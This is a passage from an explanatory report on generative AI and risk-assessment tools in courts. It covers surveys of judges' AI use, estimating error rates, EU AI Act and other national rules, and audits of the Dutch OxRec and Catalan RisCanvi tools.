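Even if the 112 judges were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points for the 60% figure and about 8 points for the 22% figure. The true share of regular users could then be between about 14% and 30%. If the judges who answered were similar to those who did not, these results rule out the idea that hardly any federal judges use AI.

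That condition matters a great deal when few people reply. A San Diego survey of judges had a response rate of only 10–12%. Let r be the response rate, u the share of respondents who use AI, and v the share of non-respondents who do. The share among all the judges is then:

s = ru + (1 − r)v

Suppose 11% of the judges surveyed reply, and half of those who reply use AI (the half is an invented figure). The share among all the judges surveyed could then be anywhere from 5.5%, if none of the others use it, to 94.5%, if all of them do. Both extremes are implausible, but the survey alone cannot rule them out. Its estimate could be too high or too low, because judges who like AI may be more eager to answer, while judges who use it against their court's policy may prefer not to.

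Judges' reports are also hard to interpret because judges may disagree about what counts as "using AI." Neals pointed out that ordinary legal research tools now have AI functions that users cannot avoid, and both judges' cite-checking tools included AI. A judge who runs a search and a judge who asks a chatbot to draft a ruling could therefore give the same answer, although the risks are very different.

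Surveys of judges can also miss what their staff do. Before the CorMedix lawyers wrote to him, Neals could have said in good faith that nobody in his chambers used generative AI for research, because he had forbidden it and the intern had not disclosed using it. An anonymous survey that included clerks and interns would be more likely to detect such use.

Records of actual use, such as the JudgeGPT logs in Pakistan, avoid some of these problems, but logs of an official tool omit what judges type into commercial chatbots on their own phones. Reports from Indian courts establish that unofficial AI use happens there, but not how often.

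### Why known cases do not give an error rate

Nobody can reliably calculate what share of rulings written with AI contain errors, because surveys count the judges who use AI rather than the rulings they write with it. The count of faulty rulings is also incomplete, since it includes only the errors that someone noticed and made public.

Let N be the number of rulings written with AI, e the share that contain a false statement from it, and k the share of those faulty rulings that become known. The number of known cases is then:

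K = N × e × k

Suppose that judges write 10,000 rulings with AI and 20 faulty ones become known. The same 20 cases are compatible with very different error rates:

| Share of faulty rulings that become known | Number of faulty rulings | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 200 | 2% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 20% |

A rise in known cases does not necessarily mean that judges are making more mistakes. Lawyers who have read about Wingate and Neals may check rulings more carefully, which would raise the number of known cases even if judges made mistakes only as often as before. The number could also rise because more judges use AI.

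The chance that someone finds an error depends on who reads the ruling. In Mississippi, New Jersey and the California dog case, the losing side reported the false material. Losing parties have a reason to look for mistakes that winners usually lack. The state of Mississippi and CorMedix also had lawyers who could compare the ruling with the case file. In the Los Angeles debt cases, few defendants respond, so there is usually nobody on the other side to make that comparison. A court that wrote default judgments with AI could therefore make many mistakes and receive few complaints.

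Whether anyone notices an error also depends on the kind of error. The state's lawyers knew who was suing their client, so they could easily recognise invented plaintiffs. *Cousins* looked like any other citation, so someone had to search for it to discover the problem. An omission from an AI-generated summary leaves nothing in the ruling to look up. Known cases are therefore likely to overrepresent false names and citations and underrepresent omissions.

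Some of the known cases may not be AI errors. People invented or misremembered precedents before generative AI existed, and it is not certain that an AI system produced *Twigg*. There is also no comparable count of false statements in rulings written without AI. Without one, even a precise error rate for AI-assisted rulings would not show whether AI had made rulings less accurate.

If two people check the same rulings separately, their results can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the first checker finds 8 errors and the second finds 6, with 4 on both lists. The second checker found half of the first checker's 8 errors. If the second checker also found half of all the errors, there are 12 in total. The two lists together contain 10 different errors, so about 2 remain undiscovered.

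This calculation assumes that the checkers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. If both look up the citations but neither reads the case file, they will miss the same omissions, and the estimate will be too low.

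## What the law requires on data, records and human decisions

A second checker can compare a ruling with the AI output behind it only if someone has kept that output, and the law determines whether anyone has to. Rules on court AI differ on who must check the data, what someone must record, who must decide, and what the affected person may learn or challenge. Many of the best-known rules are advisory. The most detailed binding rules are in the AI Act, a 2024 regulation of the European Union (EU). It divides duties between providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, such as courts and probation services, which use them.

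### Which court systems count as high-risk

Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, listed in *Annex III*. Point 8 covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. *Recital 61* cites the risk of "potential biases, errors and opacity" as the reason, and excludes purely administrative uses, such as anonymising judgments. Point 6 covers tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess someone's risk of reoffending, and the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid put OxRec in that category.

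Since February 2025 the Act has also banned systems that predict crime solely by profiling a person, meaning by automatically evaluating their personal data. The inspectors treated OxRec as high-risk rather than banned, although it appears to fit that description, because the probation worker's final estimate does not rest on profiling alone. The tool's legality therefore depends on what the worker adds, and the same inspectors saw a risk that the worker's contribution was not meaningful.

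A system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends. This leaves a gap for general chatbots, because a company that sells one for everyday writing does not intend it for judges. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, so a court that officially adopts a chatbot to draft rulings could become its legal provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the original company to help in such cases with documentation, known limitations and technical access. But the company has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system, so a court could have a provider's obligations without the information it needs to meet them.

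### The exemption for preparatory tasks

A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk and does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Under Article 6(3), a system qualifies if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing a human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

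Software that reads names from a filing to route it probably qualifies for the exemption, and so does a tool that corrects the spelling in a finished ruling. According to the European Commission, a system that drafts decisions in small claims cases does not qualify because it is too close to the decision. The Commission also explains, in its examples for law enforcement, that a risk assessment tool cannot qualify if it profiles people.

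Summaries of the case file are harder to classify. A summary that leaves out or plays down some of the evidence may lead a judge to disregard that evidence, as Satterthwaite (2025) points out in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, yet a vendor can call the summary preparatory because the judge still has to decide. Satterthwaite, the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, considers it extremely difficult in practice to separate tools that only assist judges from tools that can interfere with their decisions. A summary that the judge will read instead of the file can materially influence the outcome, so the exemption should not apply to it.

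Providers assess for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include sections on self-assessment and on preventing circumvention. The Digital Omnibus removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the registration form, so the public will be able to see which exemption a provider claims for a court tool but not why the provider thinks it applies. Law enforcement tools are registered in a part of the database that the public cannot see.

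### Whether a fixed formula is AI

These duties apply only to AI systems. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. The Dutch probation service told the inspectors that OxRec falls outside this definition because it does not keep learning while staff use it.

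The definition says only that a system *may* adapt, so that argument fails. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) add in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* that most machine-learning systems stop learning before anyone uses them. A definition that required continuous learning would exclude most of what people call AI.

The harder dispute is about inference. The inspectors reason that OxRec's developers took data on Swedish prisoners, labelled by whether and when each one reoffended, and used a statistical method to work out how facts about the prisoners related to reoffending. Supervised machine learning works the same way. Bijlsma and colleagues find this argument convincing at first sight but discuss two objections.

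The Commission's guidelines exclude simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. OxRec does not seem to qualify, because a rule of thumb like that could not reproduce how it combines many facts.

The other, more serious objection is that, on a narrow reading of the Act, a neural network infers but Cox regression does not. With Cox regression, researchers decide in advance which facts to include and how they combine, and the computer only estimates the weights. A neural network can detect that young defendants with many convictions form a separate risk group without researchers specifying that combination. But naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, also only estimates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists routinely call it machine learning. Whether people call a method statistics or AI seems to depend partly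 on their field.

The inspectors also concluded that STATIC-99R and the two other tools for sexual offences are not AI, because people devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues doubt this distinction because these tools also rest on statistical research, and the exclusion for human-made rules seems meant for software that sorts or filters a database. Some risk tools also exist as paper forms, which are not machine-based, so the Act could cover the same questions and points on a screen but not on paper.

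The Commission's guidelines favour a broad reading but are not binding, so the EU Court of Justice will have to decide. A broad reading could cover much of the ordinary statistics that schools, banks and hospitals use, while a narrow one would exclude scores that can affect a person's liberty, a use that legislators explicitly listed as high-risk. OxRec's swapped formulas and mistyped weight would have done the same harm if a committee had invented the weights, which suggests that how a tool was developed is a poor test of whether it needs supervision.

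### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties for courts were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Its recitals explain that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The Dutch inspectors gave 2 August 2030 as the date by which OxRec would have to meet most of the requirements, because it was already in use. That date still holds. The amended Article 111 keeps it for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, with these results:

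| High-risk system in the justice field | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Put into service from 2 December 2027 onwards | Immediately |
| Older, for a public authority, design unchanged | By 2 August 2030 |
| Older, with a significant design change from 2 December 2027 onwards | From the change |
| Older, not for a public authority, design unchanged | Never |

The last row could cover a tool that a private arbitration company already uses.

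The cut-off may influence when agencies repair their tools. If the probation service brings back OxRec with new weights before December 2027, it could have until 2030 to comply, but if it does so a month after the cut-off, the duties could apply at once. An agency that discovers a fault in 2028 might hesitate to redesign its tool. Correcting a typing error in the code arguably restores the intended design instead of changing it, but re-estimating all the weights is harder to describe that way.

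### Who must check the data

Article 10 requires the provider to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. A provider that wanted to apply weights derived from data on Swedish prisoners to Dutch suspects would have to address the differences between the two groups.

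Testing for discrimination often requires data on ethnicity, which privacy law restricts. The Digital Omnibus allows providers and deployers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This could help the probation service find out whether OxRec's neighbourhood score disadvantages people with a migration background. The new article does not oblige deployers to look for bias.

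The Act requires much less checking of the facts in an individual case. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A court could satisfy this by using the right kind of criminal record, even if a defendant's record wrongly lists a missed hearing.

The duty to correct that entry comes from data protection law. Both the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the EU directive for criminal justice require organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take reasonable steps to fix mistakes. The directive also requires authorities to distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible. Dutch authorities already had such duties while they left convictions under the wrong names, so the legal right to accurate data did not ensure that anyone corrected the records.

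Since August 2025, companies that make the models underlying generative AI have had to write technical documentation and publish a summary of the training content. A court might learn from the summary that a model's training data included public legal websites. But the summary need not list individual judgments, so the court could not be sure that the cases it used to test the model were absent from the training data.

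### What someone must record

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation, and the systems must automatically log events that help people detect risks and monitor performance. Article 12 sets a detailed minimum for these logs only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, where the log must identify the people who verified the result. The log of an AI system used in court could therefore meet the Act's requirements without showing whether the judge opened any source documents.

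Providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Errors can take longer than that to surface. If a Mississippi court had kept logs for only six months, those for Wingate's order of July 2025 would have been gone by late January 2026, seven months before the appeal judges questioned the false citation. The coding mistakes in OxRec lasted about seven years. National legislators could solve this by requiring courts to keep the logs until the time for appeals has run out.

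Article 27 requires a public body to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The body must describe how and how often it will use the system, who may be affected, what harm could result, how people will supervise the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The Digital Omnibus lets deployers refer to their existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it, and the EU's AI Office will provide a questionnaire.

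This assessment records what an organisation expects, and only later testing can show how often the system is wrong. Organisations may also fail to write it, just as the Dutch probation service skipped the data protection assessments the GDPR required for its tools.

### Who must decide

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use. The reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject that output and stop the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements resemble the conditions that Gaube and colleagues set for effective oversight, but a court can formally meet them without evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

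The article also explicitly mentions automation bias and requires that reviewers be able to remain aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this rule for focusing on providers, because the working context also causes the bias. A vendor can add an on-screen warning, but the court decides how much time its staff have for each case. It is also difficult to prove that someone was not aware enough of a bias. The bias often persists after people have learned about it, so even full awareness might not prevent many errors.

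A separate duty to train staff already applies, but the Digital Omnibus weakened it. Providers and deployers previously had to do what they could to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level.

In advice that the inspectors quote, the Dutch data protection authority says that for a reviewer's decision to be meaningful, the official must know how the automated process works and be able to judge whether its result is justified in the case at hand. Probation workers who could not see OxRec's weights, and did not know that it did not account for psychosis, could hardly meet that standard.

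National authorities will supervise AI systems used in courts. The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose provider also made the underlying model, but it excludes those for the administration of justice. The national authorities may not interfere with judges' work on cases. They can examine whether a tool functions as documented, but only an appeal court can decide whether a judge gave the tool's output too much weight.

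### What the affected person may learn

Deployers of high-risk systems that help make decisions about people must tell those people that the system is in use. For law enforcement tools, the criminal justice directive governs this notice instead, and it allows states to delay or restrict the information, for example to protect an investigation.

Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It does not give people the formula, the training data or the logs. The explanation will be more useful if it is detailed. For example, a man whose record wrongly shows a missed hearing could find the mistake if the court told him that his score included one missed hearing last year, but not if it told him only that a risk score was among the factors the judge considered.

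The right to an explanation under Article 86 also has a gap for probation tools. It applies when the *deployer* makes a decision based on the system's output. The probation service deploys OxRec but only advises, and the judge who decides may never have used the software. A client might therefore have no right to an explanation from either of them.

It is also unclear when the right under Article 86 takes effect. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone the article, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027, so few people are likely to succeed with a request before then.

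### When a score counts as the decision

Data protection law has faced the same difficulty, where one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored a loan applicant whom a bank then turned down. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

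The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. According to the referring German court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also wanted to close a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision, or from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Loomis had a similar problem with COMPAS.

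Three obstacles limit the SCHUFA ruling's effect in criminal courts. First, the criminal justice directive, not the GDPR, applies when police, prosecutors or criminal courts process data to deal with offences. The directive's rule on automated decisions uses similar words, but the ruling did not interpret it. Second, the directive permits automated decisions if a law authorises them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. Third, data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a defendant would usually have to raise the point with a judge.

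The ruling may affect probation services more directly. The Dutch inspectors applied the GDPR to the probation service. Its workers often agree with OxRec, but that alone does not prove that they drew strongly on the score. A court would need better evidence, such as how often workers change their assessment after seeing the score.

Where Article 22 applies, trade secrecy protects an organisation less than it protected Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, in Wisconsin. In a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the organisation used their data to reach the result. An organisation that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides what the person may see.

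### Rules in the United States, Brazil and China

The US federal judiciary circulated interim guidance on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's first faulty order. The guidance permits AI use but warns judges not to delegate core judicial functions such as deciding cases. It advises users to verify AI output independently and consider whether to disclose that they used AI, and encourages courts to adopt their own policies.

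California's Rule 10.430 requires courts that allow generative AI to have a policy for its use by court staff and by judges doing administrative work. The policy must protect confidential information and require users to check the output. For judges deciding cases, California has only a non-binding standard. The version of Senate Bill 574 that the state Senate passed in January 2026 required lawyers to verify citations and barred arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI, but it did not cover judges.

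Brazil goes further. Resolution 615/2025 of the National Council of Justice, which oversees nearly all the country's courts, bans systems that do not allow human review. It also bans tools that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict reoffending as a basis for judicial decisions, which appears to rule out COMPAS at sentencing. Judges may use generative AI to help draft a ruling and may choose whether to mention it, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits.

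A December 2022 opinion from China's Supreme People's Court states that AI may not replace judges, that its results are only for reference, and that users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time. This freedom may be limited in practice. Satterthwaite reports that Chinese courts use AI to monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which gives judges an incentive to conform. Judges who expect to explain every departure from an AI suggestion to a superior have less authority than the rule implies.

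| Rule | Status | What parties learn about AI use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding, mostly from December 2027 | Notice, with exceptions |
| US federal interim guidance | Advisory | Users should consider disclosure |
| California, court staff and administration | Binding | Disclosure if AI wrote the whole of a public text |
| California, judges deciding cases | Advisory | Judges should consider disclosure |
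| Brazil, generative AI in drafting | Binding | Judge may mention it, internal record compulsory |
| China, 2022 opinion | Court policy | Courts should explain each tool's functions and limits |

### International guidance

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a treaty, so it can bind the countries that ratify it. It requires them to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights and to protect judicial independence, but it leaves the details to national law. CEPEJ's guidelines on generative AI, which do not bind judges, call for transparent, verified and cautious use in courts.

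Satterthwaite's recommendations are not binding either, but she bases them on binding treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, which she interprets as a right to a human judge. Some of her proposals are stricter than EU law. She recommends that authorities never use predictive analytics as a basis for detention, whereas the AI Act allows risk scores under conditions. She also wants AI evidence from private companies to meet the same standards as other forensic evidence, and she wants key information about judicial AI systems to be public so that people can challenge those systems.

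She is sceptical of rules that rely on verification, because judges cannot look inside a model to see whether flawed data influenced an answer, and repeating the tool's work by hand cancels the time saved. She advises courts to find out whether verification is feasible before they give a task to an AI tool. A court could do this by timing how long a clerk needs to check a summary against the file.

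UNESCO has published a toolkit and guidelines for courts and, according to Satterthwaite, warns that judges may start writing reasons to justify why they did *not* follow a system, rather than explain the decision itself. The Dutch probation service had a rule with this effect, because workers had to give reasons for departing from OxRec. Requiring reasons for both agreement and disagreement would at least not make agreement the easier choice. Guidance has also been slow to reach courts. In a 2023 UNESCO survey that Satterthwaite cites, 44% of judges and other justice staff had used AI for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines.

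### Whether judges should have to disclose their use of AI

Supporters of mandatory disclosure argue that parties cannot contest an influence they do not know about. Disclosure would also show lawyers what to check. If a ruling stated that the judge had relied on an AI-generated summary of the witness statements, the losing side could compare the ruling with the original statements and look for omissions. Disclosure matters most when the AI output never appears in the ruling, and less for invented citations, which anyone can check.

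Opponents point out that "use of AI" has no clear limit. If the duty covered the AI functions in ordinary legal research tools, nearly every ruling would carry the same notice, and lawyers would soon ignore it. A narrower duty could cover only AI that summarised evidence, proposed an outcome or wrote part of the reasoning.

Another objection to disclosing AI use is that judges do not reveal which clerk wrote a draft or what they discussed in private, and that this confidentiality lets them change their minds freely. On this view, the judge signs the ruling and is responsible for all of it, so it does not matter who or what drafted it. But a clerk works under the judge's supervision and can explain a mistake, while a commercial chatbot may process confidential evidence on a company's servers. A notice could name the tool and the task without revealing the judge's prompts or earlier drafts.

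Disclosure could also encourage appeals against the use of AI itself, even if the ruling is sound. An Argentine court annulled a conviction after finding a line left over from a chatbot, which shows that such appeals can succeed without a false citation. Legislators could require the appellant to identify an error or an improper delegation of the decision. That would reduce weak appeals, but the parties would have to find the error themselves.

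Enforcement may be the most serious difficulty. Neals could not have disclosed his intern's use of ChatGPT, because he did not know about it. If disclosure harms judges' reputations, some may hide their use of AI or move it to a private phone, and parties who see no notice would then wrongly assume that no AI was used. Automatic records such as Brazil's do not depend on the judge's honesty, but they cover only the court's own systems. They would help litigants more if an appeal court could order their release.

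The AI Act does not settle the debate. Its notice duty will cover high-risk court systems, but probably not a judge's informal use of a general chatbot. Article 50 separately requires organisations to label AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even if that includes court rulings, the duty does not apply when a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A judge who signs a ruling would normally claim to have done both.

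## How audits, documentation and review procedures work

Courts and agencies can choose from several checks, which catch different errors and require different kinds of access. A judge's signature on a ruling does not show which of these checks, if any, someone carried out.

| Check | Error it can catch | Who can do it | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing scores | Software that departs from the formula | Anyone who can follow the formula | Formula, inputs and reported score |
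| Comparing inputs with source records | Misread or missing facts | A second staff member, partly software | Criminal records, court files, jail logs |
| Correction by the person affected | Wrong facts that this person knows about | Defendant and lawyer | List of inputs, and time before the decision |
| Local validation | Poor predictions for local people | Researchers | Scores linked to later outcomes |
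| Documentation | Use on the wrong people or for the wrong purpose | Developer writes it, court and users read it | Developer's data and test results |
| Logs | Errors that someone has to trace afterwards | Auditor or appeal court | Automatic records, kept long enough |
| Opening every cited authority | Invented or misdescribed precedents | Someone who did not write the draft | Legal database |

### Recomputing scores

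Recalculating a few scores from the published formula would have exposed the coding mistakes in OxRec. This check cannot reveal a wrong answer entered into the tool or a badly chosen weight, because the new calculation uses the same answers and weights.

Auditors in Catalonia did this on a large scale with RisCanvi, a tool the region's prisons have used since 2009. When a prisoner applies for parole, the judge typically receives a report that includes RisCanvi's conclusions, according to Desmarais (2024), in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*. The tool rates five risks: self-directed violence, violence inside prison, breach of sentence, general reoffending and violent reoffending. A short screening version uses 10 facts and rates each risk as high or low. The full version uses 43 facts and adds a medium category.

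*Informe Tiresias* (2024) reports the results of an audit that the Catalan justice department commissioned from the data company Dribia Data Research. The auditors rebuilt all ten formulas, one for each risk and version, and ran them on the department's past assessments. Six of the rebuilt formulas gave a different risk level from the recorded one in fewer than 1% of cases. The largest discrepancy was 8%, in the full version for self-directed violence. The auditors could not tell whether the code or the data caused it, because they had no test environment in which to follow the calculation step by step.

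A comparison of the code with its documentation also showed a mismatch in the screening version for breach of sentence. The documents set the cut-off for high risk at 3.20, but the code used 0.97. Dribia Data Research used 0.97 in its own version to match the working system, so its recalculation could not show which value was right. If an auditor copies a number from the code, the recalculation will repeat any typing error in it, so the formula should come from a separate source.

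### Checking the facts behind a score

To catch a misread record, a second person has to go back to the sources and answer the tool's questions again. That person should not see the first set of answers, which could influence their own. They also need the same access to criminal records as the first person, which usually rules out outsiders.

Software can do part of this work for every case. A court could compare the date of each missed hearing with jail records and flag any hearing that took place while the defendant was in custody. That would catch the overlooked jail stay if the counties shared their records. In Catalonia, more than 100 validators review the data for RisCanvi, according to Desmarais. But the platform is not fully connected to the prison service's other data, so software cannot compare a new entry with evidence already on file.

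If the source record is wrong, a second scorer will usually repeat the mistake. The person affected may be able to spot it, but only if they see the individual answers before the decision, including details such as the date of each missed hearing. Even then, someone without a lawyer may not realise that an old entry matters. Eticas, a company that audits algorithms, concluded that RisCanvi was "not known by those whom it impacts the most, inmates".

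### How many files to check

Going back to the records takes staff time, so a court will usually check only a sample. Let e be the share of cases with an error and d the share of those errors that the checker recognises. The chance of finding at least one error in n randomly chosen cases is then:

P = 1 − (1 − ed)ⁿ

If 5% of cases are wrong and the checker recognises every error, there is a 95% chance that a given file contains no error. The chance of finding no errors in 59 files is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so checking 59 files gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The table shows the sample needed for the same chance at other error rates, assuming a large caseload.

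| Share of cases wrong | Checker recognises every error | Checker recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

A court's files can contain errors even when a sample of them has none. If 1% of cases are wrong, a check of 59 files will find no errors about 55% of the time, even if the checker never overlooks one. In a court with 10,000 cases a year, that could leave 100 wrong cases undetected.

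Measuring the error rate takes more work than finding one error. To estimate a rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, a court would need to check roughly 460 files. At 20 minutes each, that would take over 150 hours, compared with about 20 hours for checking 59 files when looking for at least one error.

A court can find errors faster if it knows where they are likely to be. Suppose 1% of all files are wrong, but 80% of the errors are in the fifth of files that mention custody in another county. The error rate in that group is 4%, so the court needs to check only 74 of those files for a 95% chance of finding an error, compared with 299 from the whole caseload. The court would learn nothing about the other files, though, so it could not estimate the overall error rate from this sample.

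Software faults are much easier to find when they alter every score, because recalculating one score can reveal the problem if the report gives the exact percentage. If the report gives only a category, some wrong scores will still fall in the correct one. OxRec's category for general reoffending was wrong in about 21% of the combinations that the Dutch inspectors tested. If the same share of real cases had been wrong, recalculating 13 randomly chosen cases would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

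A small sample can miss a fault that affects few people. The smallest discrepancy in the Catalan audit affected 0.32% of cases, and someone recalculating random cases by hand would have needed 935 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. The auditors did not have to sample, because a computer can recalculate every score. Sampling is necessary only for checks that require a person to read something.

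### Comparing predictions with outcomes

A tool can be free of coding mistakes and still lack evidence that it works on the local population. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found no coding mistakes in the three Dutch tools for sexual offences, but nobody had validated two of them, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, on a Dutch population. The validation of the third, STATIC-99R, used data from 1995 to 2002.

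Validation should include error rates as well as the AUC. These are Dribia Data Research's results for the full version of RisCanvi:

| Risk | AUC | Rated high among those with a later incident | Rated high among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed violence | 0.80 | 49% | 12% |
| Violence inside prison | 0.75 | 56% | 21% |
| Violent reoffending | 0.68 | 28% | 10% |
| General reoffending | 0.65 | 19% | 6% |
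| Breach of sentence | 0.64 | 44% | 24% |

All five AUCs count as "good" or better on the scale that Zottola and colleagues used for the PSA. Yet fewer than one in five people who reoffended had a high rating for general reoffending. Lowering the cut-off would give more of them a high rating, but also more people who do not reoffend. The AUC would stay the same, so a court cannot use it to judge whether the cut-off is sensible. The two reoffending results also come from a smaller sample of people released in 2015.

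A high share of correct ratings can be just as misleading. The screening version rated the risk of breach of sentence correctly in 96% of cases, but it did not give a high rating to anyone who later committed a breach. Breaches followed only about 0.5% of assessments, so a tool that rated everyone as low risk would have been right about 99.5% of the time. The disputed cut-off does not explain this failure, because the documented value of 3.20 would have produced even fewer high ratings.

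Successful prevention can also make a correct prediction look wrong. If staff support a prisoner rated at high risk of self-harm and he does not hurt himself, the validation counts the prediction as a false alarm. RisCanvi's platform has no access to records of such interventions, so the auditors could not separate prevented incidents from mistaken predictions.

Results also take a long time. Dribia Data Research recommends tracking reoffending for five years after an assessment, so the outcomes of assessments made in 2026 would be complete only in 2031. In a master's thesis on RisCanvi, *Algorithmic determination of recidivism outcomes for improved risk prediction*, Singh (2025) points out that identifying what people did after release is complex and slow. This delays evaluations and leaves tools dependent on old training data.

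### Two audits of RisCanvi

Eticas audited RisCanvi from outside. Its *Automating (In)Justice* describes the work as the first adversarial audit of an AI criminal justice system in Europe. The auditors interviewed inmates, lawyers and psychologists, and analysed data on about 3,600 prisoners released in 2015, which they said was the only public dataset. They found "substantial deficiencies" in the tool's reliability. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who led the tool's design, replied that the algorithm had changed substantially since 2015.

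Dribia Data Research seems to have started from the same public file for its reoffending results, but its version included identification numbers, which let it link the people in the file to the department's own assessments. The link mattered because the file contained no risk factors for 855 of its 3,562 people. The company also saw the source code, but only in the second phase of its work. It recommends publishing the code and anonymised data so that others can repeat such checks.

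A drawback of inside access was that the audit's listed team included three prison department officials as well as three people from the company, although only the company's staff wrote the report. They interviewed officials and researchers, whereas Eticas spoke to prisoners and their lawyers. An outside audit cannot examine every part of a system, as an auditor acknowledged to Computer Weekly, but it can find enough to raise concerns and prompt action.

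The findings on discrimination depended on how the auditors defined it. Dribia Data Research reported no serious discriminatory bias in the full version by sex, age or nationality. It counted a difference as discriminatory only if the error rate was clearly higher for women, foreigners or people under 30. For self-directed violence, Spaniards wrongly received a high rating about twice as often as foreigners, but this did not count as discriminatory under that definition. The screening version missed women who later harmed themselves 1.34 times as often as it missed men who did.

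Neither audit established how RisCanvi affects decisions. Gemma Galdon Clavell, who heads Eticas, told Desmarais that no one had measured how people handle the algorithm's suggestions. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that professionals seem to agree with the algorithm in the great majority of cases, but, as with OxRec, agreement alone does not show how much it influences them.

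An audit of an algorithm also cannot show whether staff use it when they should. Andrés Pueyo and a colleague later studied 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022. They found that 79% had no valid assessment at the time, according to *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025) in the Catalan newspaper ARA. Some prisoners' assessments had passed the six-month limit, and staff had not yet assessed others. The study looked at full assessments, so some of these prisoners may have had a screening.

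The justice department told ARA that the audit had confirmed a "robust predictive capacity". Government sources put RisCanvi's success rate at 75% to 80%. That range matches the AUCs for the two kinds of violence that the full version predicts best, but an AUC is not the percentage of predictions that are correct. The AUCs for reoffending were lower. The department said it was recalibrating the tool and expected to be using the new version in 2025.

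### Documentation and logs

Good documentation can prevent a court from buying an unsuitable tool or using a suitable one for the wrong purpose. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab describe two common formats. A datasheet covers a dataset's structure, purpose and possible biases, while a model card covers a model's training data, intended uses, limits and test results. Probation workers who read a model card for OxRec could have learned that the score did not take psychosis into account. The card could not have listed coding mistakes that nobody had found.

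RisCanvi's auditors found no record of how its developers had trained the formulas introduced in 2017, so they had to assume that the method was logistic regression and could not repeat the training. The code also had no technical description, and any question about it had to go to one consultant at an outside supplier. A court can reduce the risk of such gaps by requiring documentation in the contract, before it depends on the supplier. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab provide sample clauses for such contracts.

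Documentation describes a system in general, while a log records what happened in a particular case. A useful log contains the inputs, the software version, the exact output, and what the user did next. Recording only a risk level, such as "high", "medium" or "low", makes later checks harder. The RisCanvi data that the auditors received gave only risk levels, without the scores behind them, so they had to calculate the AUCs from their own reconstruction instead of the working system's scores.

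With generative AI, the log must include the generated text. The same prompt can produce different answers, so an auditor cannot reliably recreate a summary from the prompt. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab recommend logs that identify individual users. Such a log could show that a judge opened a witness statement after reading the summary, but not whether the judge read the statement carefully.

### Opening every cited authority

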